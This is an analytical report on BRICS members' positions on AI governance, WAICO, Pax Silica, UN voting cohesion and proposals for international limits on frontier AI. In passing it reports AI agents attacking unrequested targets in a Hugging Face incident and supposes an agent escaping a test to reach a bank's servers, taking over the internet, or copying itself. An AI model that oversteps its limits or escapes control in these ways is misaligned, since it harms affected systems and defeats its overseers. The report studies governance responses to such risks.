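Pax Silica has produced few results so far. Bean, who supports it, names a training project with Stanford University and a pilot to modernise port and customs systems in Panama as its notable achievements. A planned industrial park in the Philippines still needed firm private partners. The next phase of the port project is to include Indonesia, which has signed the WAICO agreement and is not in Pax Silica. A country can therefore benefit from the US-led group's projects without joining it.

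### Why India stayed out of WAICO

India was the only one of the five original BRICS countries that did not sign. It sent officials of joint-secretary rank to the Shanghai conference but stayed out because it worried about Chinese influence over critical technology, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World. China plans to extend WAICO's work through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, both of which include India. Indian diplomats may therefore have to negotiate over WAICO projects without a vote in its Council.

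India has not tied itself entirely to the United States either. Bhandari expects it to keep guarding against dependence on American technology. An example of that danger came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until the company added safeguards. An Indian hospital or bank that relied on one of those models could have suddenly lost access to it.

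India would need strong models of its own to escape this risk, but it has been slow to spend. It spent 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it set aside for AI in the year to March 2026.

### The American draft letter

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. In the draft, the department wrote that a government could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones, and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China or WAICO, but a US official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

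The undated draft is good evidence of what some American officials wanted, but it is not settled policy. The State Department would not comment on it. In September there was still no public sign that Kazakhstan, the only country known to be in both groups, had received such a demand.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses Pax Silica of building "an exclusive small circle". WAICO is formally more open, since any state may apply. But China also uses access to technology and minerals to gain influence, and could pressure governments that depend on Chinese models.

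### Joining both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. It has long tried to stay on good terms with competing powers and has something to offer each of them. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). When President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev visited Shanghai in July, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed agreements with a stated value of more than $15 billion, some of which involved Huawei and a data centre complex.

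Kazakh mines can sell uranium to American power stations regardless of what Kazakhstan does in Shanghai. Data centres are harder to arrange, because American officials might refuse to license advanced chips for a site with Huawei equipment or Chinese engineers. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said in January that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", which leaves room for compromise on individual projects.

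The slow ratification of WAICO's agreement also helps Kazakhstan, which could leave its signature in place and delay ratification. That would avoid offending China and give Washington a reason to wait. If Kazakhstan ratified and later wanted to leave, it would have to give a year's notice. Tokayev has shown no sign of backing away. In September he said AI must not become an instrument of geopolitical confrontation and that his country's approach matched Beijing's.

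Governments can also hedge without joining both groups. Uzbekistan signed only the WAICO agreement, but Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said in August that it would "like to have access to both" American chips and models and cheaper Chinese ones, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). India does much the same from within the US-led group. This works as long as suppliers judge each sale separately, but it would fail if the United States made chip sales conditional on leaving WAICO.

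### Chinese standards or a seat for excluded states?

Critics suspect that WAICO will spread Chinese technical standards. Its functions include coordinating standards, its headquarters are in China, and most members have few engineers able to draft competing standards. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes China's strategy as "selective shaping", in which it concentrates on areas where it is strong, such as standards and training. China also launched an initiative at the Shanghai conference on how AI agents from different makers should recognise and work with each other.

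Standards for AI agents could give Chinese companies a lasting advantage. Suppose WAICO adopted a Chinese method for agents to prove their identity, and Ethiopia required it in government contracts. Chinese suppliers would already comply, while Indian and American companies would have to change their products. Switching years later might be expensive for Ethiopia because all its systems would use the same method.

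Supporters can answer that many of these governments had little say before. Only four of the 37 countries on the August list (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) attended the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. In WAICO they can all vote, propose working groups and stand for the chair. The UN's Global Dialogue also includes them, but it meets only two days a year, whereas WAICO will have a permanent secretariat and can run projects.

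The agreement supports the claim about a seat more than the claim about Chinese standards, because China has no veto in the Council. The critics may still prove right in practice, because a government that hopes for free training and cheap data centres will hesitate to vote against the host, and votes matter less if one country writes nearly all the drafts. SESEC treats the question as open, which is reasonable because the organisation was still choosing its leaders in August.

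A Chinese standard could help frontier AI safety, depending on what it covered. If WAICO created a common test based on the loss-of-control concerns of China's cybersecurity standards committee, Ethiopia could use it to check Chinese models before buying them. A standard that covered only labels and data formats would help little with this.

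## Does the record show a common BRICS position?

BRICS members have differed on more than WAICO. Their leaders agreed on a statement about AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, but a few months later their diplomats did not all vote the same way on military AI at the UN. The members share a position on the UN's role and on access to technology, but it hardly covers severe harm from frontier AI, and no joint project supports it.

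### Three tests for a bloc position

A group of states has a bloc position in the full sense if its members use the same wording, make the same recorded choices, and take joint action that requires them to spend money or give up a benefit. Wording alone is weak evidence because a consensus text can hide disagreement. Ferreira (2024), in *Harmonizando interesses*, therefore compared the records of BRICS summits with the members' votes in the UN General Assembly. Joint action that requires sacrifice matters because governments rarely give something up for a view they do not hold.

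BRICS has a common position on AI governance in general, at least in wording. In Rio, its leaders put the UN at the centre and supported national sovereignty and wider access. On frontier AI safety they share much less, mainly a call for ultimate human authority and two sentences on AGI. Even agreement on wording is not guaranteed. BRICS foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement for the first time in September 2024, and failed again in April 2025, according to the Quincy Institute's *Is BRICS Losing Its Mojo?* Egypt and Ethiopia had refused to endorse South Africa for a seat on a reformed Security Council. The leaders adopted their AI statement less than three months after the second failure, so AI was evidently an easier subject to agree on.

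Asking whether members share the costs of a common position is a demanding but fair test, because BRICS members have done so in finance. In 2014 the group's five members agreed to found the New Development Bank and to pool currency reserves for use in a crisis. The nearest equivalent for AI is a China-BRICS centre for policy dialogue, technology exchange and training. *Opportunities and Challenges of BRICS Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, 2026) describes the centre as a Chinese initiative. China presumably pays for most of it. Members have no known joint budget for testing frontier models.

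### The eleven members side by side

The table lists each government's recorded choices. The two votes from 2025 took place in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. On the Scientific Panel, AP named Russia and China among the states in favour, but most other members' votes are uncertain.

| BRICS member | AI summit texts endorsed, out of four | Scientific Panel, 2026 | Military AI, 2025 | Nuclear command, 2025 | WAICO | Pax Silica |
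|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3 | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes | Signed | No |
| China | 3 | Yes | Yes | Abstained | Signed and ratified | No |
| Egypt | 1 | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes | No known signature | No known membership |
| Ethiopia | 1 | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes | Signed | No |
| India | 4 | Yes or absent | Yes | Abstained | Not signed | Joined |
| Indonesia | 4 | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes | Signed | No |
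| Iran | 1 | Almost certainly yes | Abstained | Yes | Signed | No |
| Russia | 1 | Yes | No | No | Signed | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 | Yes or absent | Abstained | Yes | No known signature | No known membership |
| South Africa | 1 | Yes or absent | Yes | Yes | Signed | No |
| UAE | 4 | Yes or absent | No vote recorded | Yes | Not signed | Joined |

Apart from the summit texts, where support depended partly on who was invited, Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia and South Africa have identical rows. Egypt differs from them only on WAICO. This group is the closest thing to a bloc in the table, and it excludes China, Russia and India.

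Saudi Arabia's row may not belong in the table at all, because the kingdom has not clearly accepted its invitation.

### The agreement index

An agreement index expresses how far a group voted the same way as a number from 0 to 1. Researchers use this version for party groups in the European Parliament, among others. Let Y be the number of yes votes, N the no votes and B the abstentions. T is their total, and M is the largest of the three. Then:

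A = (M − (T − M)/2) / T

The formula takes the number of members in the largest camp and subtracts half a point for each member outside it. It gives 1 if everyone votes the same way and 0 if the group splits evenly three ways.

For WAICO, joining can count as yes and not joining as no. Seven members joined and four did not, so T is 11 and M is 7, and the index is (7 − 4/2)/11 = 5/11, or about 0.45. With only two options, the lowest possible score for eleven members is 0.32, from a six-to-five split, so 0.45 is closer to the minimum than it looks.

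The same formula works for UN votes, and for the whole UN as well as for BRICS.

| UN vote | BRICS members: yes–no–abstained | Index for BRICS | Index for all states that voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2025 | 7–1–2 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Nuclear command, 2025 | 8–1–2 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

BRICS members were much less united than the UN as a whole on military AI. They were slightly more united than the rest of the world on nuclear command, but the rest of the world was badly split.

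The BRICS index needs to be compared with the index for all states. Every BRICS member that voted on the Scientific Panel's appointment supported it, which gives a perfect index of 1. But the index for all states in that vote was 0.95, so the result is very weak evidence of a distinct BRICS position. Hooijmaaijers and Keukeleire (2016) warn in *Voting Cohesion of the BRICS Countries in the UN General Assembly, 2006−2014* that a group may look cohesive when nearly every state in the Assembly agrees.

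### How the index can mislead

The formula ignores absent states. If only two of the eleven members, China and Russia, had voted on the Panel, BRICS would still have scored 1. On military AI, the committee recorded no vote by the UAE. A yes would have raised the index from 0.55 to 0.59, and a no or an abstention would have lowered it to 0.45.

Because the group is so small, one country can also change the results. Without Saudi Arabia, the index rises to 0.67 for military AI and falls to 0.55 for nuclear command, which reverses their order. For WAICO it rises from 0.45 to 0.55. Saudi Arabia's diplomatic ambiguity therefore affects the index as much as a real policy change in another country would.

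The index depends even more on which decisions are included. Pax Silica, a US-led group that two members have joined and nine have not, gives an index of 0.73. This is the highest score for unity on any of the divisive questions, but joining was hardly an option for China, Russia and Iran.

Votes on the autonomous weapons resolutions could be cited as evidence of growing unity. Assuming that every member that neither opposed the resolutions nor abstained voted yes, the index for today's eleven members rose from 0.18 in 2023 to 0.32 in 2024 and 0.45 in 2025. India and the UAE account for the whole increase, and the resolution may have changed more than India's position did.

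Hooijmaaijers and Keukeleire's formula can give a very different result. It gives a vote 1 point if all countries in the group vote the same way, half a point if some abstain and the rest agree, and 0 if at least one votes yes and another no. BRICS scores 0 on both military AI and nuclear command because Russia voted no. This score is useful for finding out whether the group can take a common position, while the agreement index is better for finding out how many members would have to change their minds to reach one.

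### How BRICS members vote on other subjects

Hooijmaaijers and Keukeleire found that the five countries did not vote together more often in the General Assembly between 2006 and 2014, even though their ministers and leaders met more often. In each of the eight annual sessions studied, all five voted the same way on between 56% and 63% of the resolutions that went to a vote. An earlier study by Peter Ferdinand had found high and growing agreement up to 2011, but it combined several sessions at a time, which made the recent trend hard to judge.

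Agreement depended heavily on the subject. In the committee that deals with decolonisation and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the five countries usually voted the same way on twelve of fourteen resolutions. In the disarmament committee, identical votes fell from 47% of resolutions in the first session to 20% in the last. The five disagreed mainly over nuclear weapons, and the three that have them often disagreed with one another as well as with Brazil and South Africa.

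The votes on military AI and nuclear command come from that same committee, so they probably make BRICS look more divided on AI than it is. The index leaves out the UN's two resolutions on civilian AI because they passed without a vote. Voting studies generally have this problem, since only about 20% to 30% of the Assembly's resolutions go to a vote. Hooijmaaijers and Keukeleire's data also end before the six newer members joined and before the Assembly voted on AI.

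Sponsorship is another way to look for joint action, because states can use it to put a subject on the agenda. Dijkhuizen and Onderco (2019) studied which UN drafts BRICS countries co-sponsored, rather than how they voted. Brazil and Indonesia co-sponsored both the text on military AI and the text on nuclear command, but neither text was a BRICS initiative.

### Is BRICS a real bloc on AI?

Some analysts treat the Rio statement as evidence of a bloc. In *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa call it a joint position of Global South countries in the contest over AI. Six months before the Rio summit, the American political scientist Joseph Nye (2025) was more sceptical of BRICS in general, arguing that the group was neither representative nor united enough to lead others.

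BRICS could have a common position on civilian AI even though its members split in UN votes on military AI. The leaders limited their Rio statement to civilian AI, so a member's vote on weapons does not contradict anything it agreed to there.

That leaves little evidence for testing the claim. The vote on the Scientific Panel concerned civilian AI, but almost every state that took part voted yes. WAICO also concerns civilian AI, and four members have not signed its agreement. Sergey Ryabkov, who negotiates for Russia in BRICS, has said that it is too early to speak of a unified framework and that no common rules have taken shape, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches*. His admission is more credible because Russia would benefit from presenting BRICS as united.

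The evidence against a bloc would be stronger if a member abandoned something in the Rio statement. The leaders supported a central role for the UN, so the coming review of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue could be a test. If India or the UAE voted to close both bodies under American pressure, even the common position on civilian AI would seem to have little substance. The case for a bloc would be much stronger than it is now if all eleven members defended both bodies, even if doing so somewhat damaged their relations with Washington.

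### Is it a Chinese agenda with followers?

China supplies much of the material. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a Fudan University report for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, lists seven documents on global AI governance from BRICS and its members. Five are Chinese, one is Emirati and one is the Rio statement. The list omits the AI ethics guidelines that Russia proposed at the 2024 summit in Kazan, which the report mentions elsewhere. Jiang's recommendations also rely on Chinese resources. For example, BRICS would model its training on China's seminars and use Chinese expertise to write guidelines for high-risk algorithms.

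WAICO's membership is also some evidence of a common BRICS position. Of the 21 BRICS members and partners, 13 (62%) have signed its agreement, compared with roughly 15% of other UN members. This does not show that BRICS led them to sign, because governments with close ties to China may be more likely to join both groups.

But members do not reliably follow China. In New Delhi, the leaders apparently declined to endorse WAICO or Xi Jinping's open-source community, and eight members supported the resolution on nuclear command although China abstained. Members also evidently decide whether to sign a Chinese agreement separately from whether to vote like China. India was the only member to vote as China did on both military AI and nuclear command, yet it stayed out of WAICO. Russia signed the WAICO agreement but voted differently from China both times.

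It would be better evidence of a Chinese agenda if members changed an established position to match China's, especially against their own interests. But if Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa rejected a Chinese draft on technical standards in a WAICO Council vote, and China accepted the result, it would be hard to keep calling them China's followers.

### Is it a shared vocabulary over different interests?

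The record best fits the reading that BRICS states agree on general principles but each interprets them to suit its own interests. Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026), in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, even present this as an advantage, calling it an "overlapping consensus", a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. They write that China and Russia use "inclusiveness" to mean an end to sanctions and access to advanced chips. India uses "fairness" to mean access to technology, while Brazil and South Africa use it to mean ethical guarantees and human rights.

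Jiang describes a similar pattern with "sovereignty", but sees it as an obstacle:

- Brazil stresses control over data, while allowing it to cross borders under agreed rules.
- India wants its own computing infrastructure.
- Russia wants domestic chips, software and models.
- South Africa includes citizens' rights to information and a say over data and algorithms.
- Saudi Arabia and the UAE connect sovereignty with energy for data centres.

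Agonnoude and colleagues, who work in Moscow, want BRICS to offer an alternative to Western regulation, while Jiang, who works in Shanghai, wants closer coordination. Both have reasons to exaggerate unity, so their agreement that BRICS members differ is some evidence that the differences are real.

Agonnoude and colleagues are less convincing when they measure change, because their counts are too small to support a trend. They counted the words "sovereignty", "inclusiveness" and "fairness" in BRICS summit declarations from 2020 to 2025. "Sovereignty" never appeared in a technological context in 2020 and appeared twice in 2025, which they interpret as a shift towards digital sovereignty. But one of the two mentions concerned satellite communications. They also counted a phrase about inclusive tourism in the 2021 declaration as technological.

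Dependence on Western technology may explain some of the differences. Jiang divides eight members into three groups. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE depend heavily on Western suppliers and try to limit the risk. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt look for alternatives, while sanctions force Russia and Iran to rely on themselves. None of the first three is known to have signed the WAICO agreement, while all of the other five except Egypt have. With only eight countries, this could be chance, but it makes sense that governments that need American chips are more careful with China.

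The differences extend to frontier AI safety. Jiang finds that BRICS countries lack a unified understanding of the risks of AI systems. The Fudan report recommends joint research on common rules, giving priority to cross-border data flows, deepfakes and the risk of losing control of AI. It also proposes common guidelines for security assessment, jointly developed platforms for responding to emergencies, and a network to help members build capacity. Members could start work on loss of control before they agree on a definition of sovereignty, because an AI agent that ignores an order to stop is a problem under all five definitions.

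Supporters of this reading can dismiss any agreement as mere vocabulary, so they should say in advance what would prove them wrong. A reasonable standard would be for India, Russia and Brazil to adopt the same test of "human oversight", apply it to their own companies' models as well as foreign ones, and accept one another's results. The term would then mean the same thing in all three countries, and a company whose model failed the test would lose sales.

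## What the positions mean for international limits on frontier AI

BRICS has no common position on frontier AI safety, so anyone who wants international limits will have to persuade its members one at a time. How many members they need to persuade depends on the type of agreement. The United States and China could reach an understanding on their own, while a broad treaty would need ratifications from dozens of states. No strict limit can work without the United States and China, because their companies build the strongest models. Other governments can make a limit easier to enforce, or give developers a place to operate outside it.

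### US-China talks at the end of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In Washington in September, they agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence". More seriously, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

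Suppose an American AI agent breaks out of a test and reaches a Chinese bank's servers. Washington could warn Beijing at once and reveal something about an unreleased model, or say nothing and risk Beijing mistaking the break-in for a state attack. An agreed definition would make it harder for officials to keep quiet.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China has also sounded willing. Xi told Trump in September that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026), and days later China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important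 pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, Bessent said the two had also agreed to involve a person in any major military operation that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than Xi's 2024 statement with Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and the word "major" is vague.

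The dialogue's next session was due by November, but there is no known public confirmation that it took place. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. So far the two leaders have agreed on a way to warn each other, but not on any limit on what their companies may build. They are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

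This route needs the consent of two leaders, who can act quickly. An informal understanding is easy to abandon, but a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Brazil and India would have no say in either, though an escaped model could also harm their networks. The two countries could reasonably ask both governments to pass on warnings to any country at risk.

### Limits agreed among companies

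In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Even the second step needs government support, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.

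Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and in the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet.

In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to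 three days, which shows that one company can do little alone.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

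An agreement among three American companies would cover the strongest models without needing any BRICS government's consent. But Chinese developers are only months behind. The American companies could lose most of their lead if they paused for half a year and the Chinese developers did not. Amodei therefore wants Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

China's foreign ministry objected to that combination. Asked about the September essay, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither the ministry nor the newspaper denied that AI is dangerous, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security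 had recently asked for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

President Ramaphosa reacted more warmly, telling BRICS leaders the day after the essay appeared that he agreed with Amodei about external checks on AI companies. China is not known to have replied officially to the November proposals. They were less than a week old in early December, too soon to expect a considered answer from India, Brazil or anyone else.

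### What countries without frontier developers can offer or withhold

A coalition of countries without frontier developers can act with only its members' consent. It cannot order Anthropic or DeepSeek to stop a training run in their home countries, but it has other means of influence.

Host countries have the most direct leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, the planned capacity of the whole AI campus in Abu Dhabi. If the UAE hosted such a run, it could require evaluators on site before supplying the electricity. It would have to be careful, though, because it needs American licences for the chips, and the developer could take the next run elsewhere.

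Minerals give some countries influence over the supply chain. China has used its rare earths in trade disputes with Washington, and the two countries' leaders had still not settled the issue in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to attract smelters. Using a mineral ban to demand safety tests would be much harder, since buyers have stocks and other suppliers, and a ban would hurt manufacturers who have nothing to do with AI.

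Access to large markets is a more practical tool. India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil together have about 2.2 billion people. If all four required the same test results before a company could sell a frontier model, many developers would probably comply, because one set of tests would give them access to all four markets. The rule would not cover models that developers use only internally. It would not have prevented the incident in which OpenAI models reached Hugging Face, because those models were still in testing.

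UN votes take less effort and achieve less, but they can start treaty talks or give an idea official standing. Wide consent could also make a limit harder to evade. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit and most other states considered it a cartel, some of those states would welcome developers who wanted to avoid it. If they had helped write the limit, they would have more reason to turn such developers away.

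### The Manchester Compact, the UN and red lines

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that he would use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

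All of these subjects except beneficial use closely match what Ramaphosa had asked of BRICS in September, so South Africa is an obvious partner for Britain. Beneficial use could include the investment he wanted alongside the rules, but Britain would have to commit money to convince governments that have heard similar promises before.

Seven BRICS members belong to the G20: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The African Union is also a G20 member. G20 leaders work by consensus, so a G20 compact would need the United States, China and Russia to accept it. Stan reported that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Britain could instead open a text for willing states to sign. That would be easier to achieve, but it would bind the leading developers only if their governments signed and then passed laws. The proposal is too recent to judge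 how BRICS governments will receive it.

The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution over American objections, but cannot make it binding. A treaty binds only the states that join. The Security Council can bind every state, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. The United States has rejected central international control over AI, so a binding UN limit on American companies is very unlikely for now.

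Russia has voted against every UN text on AI in weapons and would probably resist a UN limit on AI models too. Its refusal would do less damage than one by the United States or China because Russia has no frontier developer. States could start a treaty without Russia, provided that chip exporters kept developers from moving large training runs there.

Campaigners want governments to start with a few prohibitions. In September 2025 Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The bans could cover leaving the launch of nuclear weapons to AI and allowing a system to copy itself without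 permission.

No such agreement was in sight in early December. The signatories signed the Call as individuals, so it does not commit any government. But some governments have taken positions close to individual red lines. Eight BRICS members voted in committee for human control of nuclear command, and China's diplomats want to ban weapons that nobody can stop. A red line against self-copying models might be harder, because a government would need access to a company's models to check compliance.

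### Why governments might refuse

Export controls make China doubt American motives. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier computing power (ABC News). Chinese negotiators could reasonably suspect that a limit on training was another way to keep China behind. American negotiators fear that China would use chips supplied under a safety agreement to catch up.

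*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that Washington use the threat of "throttling" to obtain limits that apply to both countries. Pressure may bring China to negotiate, but other governments would notice that it also confirmed what Chinese officials say about American intentions.

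Many governments also want open-weight models, and China wants to supply them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI while it was talking to Washington. Users have made more than 300,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to The Next Web. No treaty could recall those versions, but a limit could apply to future releases. Governments would accept it more easily if it covered only models that failed a published test for severe danger.

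The fear that a pause would lock in the current ranking of countries in AI is strongest in those that hope to build advanced models themselves, such as India. Mithun MK shares this fear. A fixed end date helps, but the leading countries could extend the pause when it expired. Applying the same tests to everyone, and letting newcomers qualify by passing them, is a better safeguard.

### A bargain of access for limits

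Belfield offers a starting point. An international agency would check whether states regulate frontier AI properly, and only states that passed could import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share benefits. BRICS and Global South governments would probably want firmer promises on access and a part in the testing. A version that took account of this could work as follows:

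1. Governments agree on what triggers the rules. In 2024 the usual sign of a frontier model was 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training. That figure would have to rise over time, and because better methods get more out of the same chips, governments would also need triggers based on ability, such as breaking into a protected network unaided.
2. The United States and China go first. Their developers report planned training runs above the trigger, admit evaluators, and hold back any model that fails until its safeguards work.
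3. The other participants apply the same rules to data centres on their territory and register large stocks of chips.
4. Access begins on the same day as the limits. Richer participants pay for a guaranteed amount of computing time, for example for hospitals and research in local languages, and developers offer models that have passed the tests at reduced prices.
5. Experts from countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya train as evaluators and join the inspection teams.
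6. Either side can respond to a breach. If a state hides a training run, it receives no more advanced chips. If the promised computing time does not arrive, the states that were due to receive it can take the matter to arbitration and get compensation.
7. Participants review the triggers and the benefits every two years.

Suppose India wanted to train a model above the trigger in 2029. It would report the plan and admit evaluators, and if the model passed, India could release it on the same terms as an American company. India might object to Chinese evaluators in its data centres. Nuclear inspection rules address this problem by letting a state reject individual inspectors but not refuse inspection altogether.

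Indonesia would give up little, because it has no plans for a model of that size, and would gain computing time and trained staff. The United States would give up the most, because it would have to let foreign evaluators into its leading companies and accept rules on chips that it now controls alone. It might still agree if the alternative was a Chinese model that nobody outside China had checked.

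Verification would be difficult. One method Belfield describes sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run cannot answer in time. The method protects trade secrets because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. But chips in a data centre serving millions of chatbot users are also busy, so evaluators inside the company would have to find out whether the chips were training a model or serving users.

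The penalty of losing imported chips would also be uneven, since it would be a disaster for the UAE's plans but less so for China, which is developing its own. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, though he thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. If Chinese chips improve, the bargain would depend more on what else China wanted from it, such as relief from other export controls or assurance about American models.

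### Where the nuclear and ozone comparisons fail

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, both offered poorer countries something in return for accepting limits.

| | Nuclear treaty, 1968 | Ozone protocol, 1987 | Possible AI bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Spread of nuclear weapons | Chemicals that destroy ozone | Training and release of dangerous models |
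| Offer to poorer countries | Civilian nuclear technology | More time, and later money for substitutes | Computing time, models and trained evaluators |
| Means of checking | Inspections of sites and materials | Trade data and air samples | Chip records and evaluators in companies |
| Permanent privileges | Five recognised nuclear powers | None | None, if newcomers can pass the same tests |

The nuclear comparison works best for chips. Belfield notes that only one to three companies in the world can carry out many steps in the AI supply chain, fewer than make any controlled nuclear good. But a finished model is unlike uranium, because a thief can copy it in hours and leave the original in place. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. If someone learned to train a dangerous model with a modest number of chips, or to spread the work over many small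 data centres, inspectors would have much less to count.

The politics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are also a warning for any talks on an "atomic agency for AI", because BRICS members have had very different experiences with the treaty. It allowed five countries, including China and Russia, to keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. India never joined and calls the treaty discriminatory. South Africa gave up its weapons and joined, while Iran spent decades in disputes over inspections.

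The ozone protocol is more encouraging, and is good evidence that money and time can persuade reluctant governments to take part. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the first limits, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund had been agreed. Every UN member has since ratified the protocol.

However, manufacturers could replace the harmful chemicals in refrigerators with other ones, and switching did not put any country at a military disadvantage. A country that gives up a more capable AI model may have no equal substitute. Breaches of the ban on these chemicals are also easier to detect, because the gases can be measured in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no such trace, although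 a very large data centre is hard to hide from satellites and power companies.

### China's BRICS presidency in 2027

As chair, China can put frontier safety on the BRICS agenda. A sensible first step would be to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident. China has to work out such a definition with the United States anyway, and a BRICS version would give ten other governments some influence over the definition, including India, which has no say in WAICO.

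China could also make safety tests a condition of sharing models in the open-source community that Xi proposed in New Delhi. Chinese companies would supply most of the models, so China could start this largely by itself. The results would be more persuasive if Indian or Brazilian evaluators repeated the tests.

BRICS ministers have little time to influence the UN's Global Dialogue in early May, since they would have to agree on something by April. The Geneva summit and the General Assembly's review follow later in the year. Meanwhile, Britain will be working on its compact in the G20, where China could support the parts that match South Africa's proposal.

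China may prefer to discuss dangerous models privately with the United States and offer BRICS only training courses and open software. That would fit its recent conduct and keep India out of a sensitive negotiation. Other members could test China's intentions by asking it for a report on the US-China dialogue at the year's first ministers' meeting.
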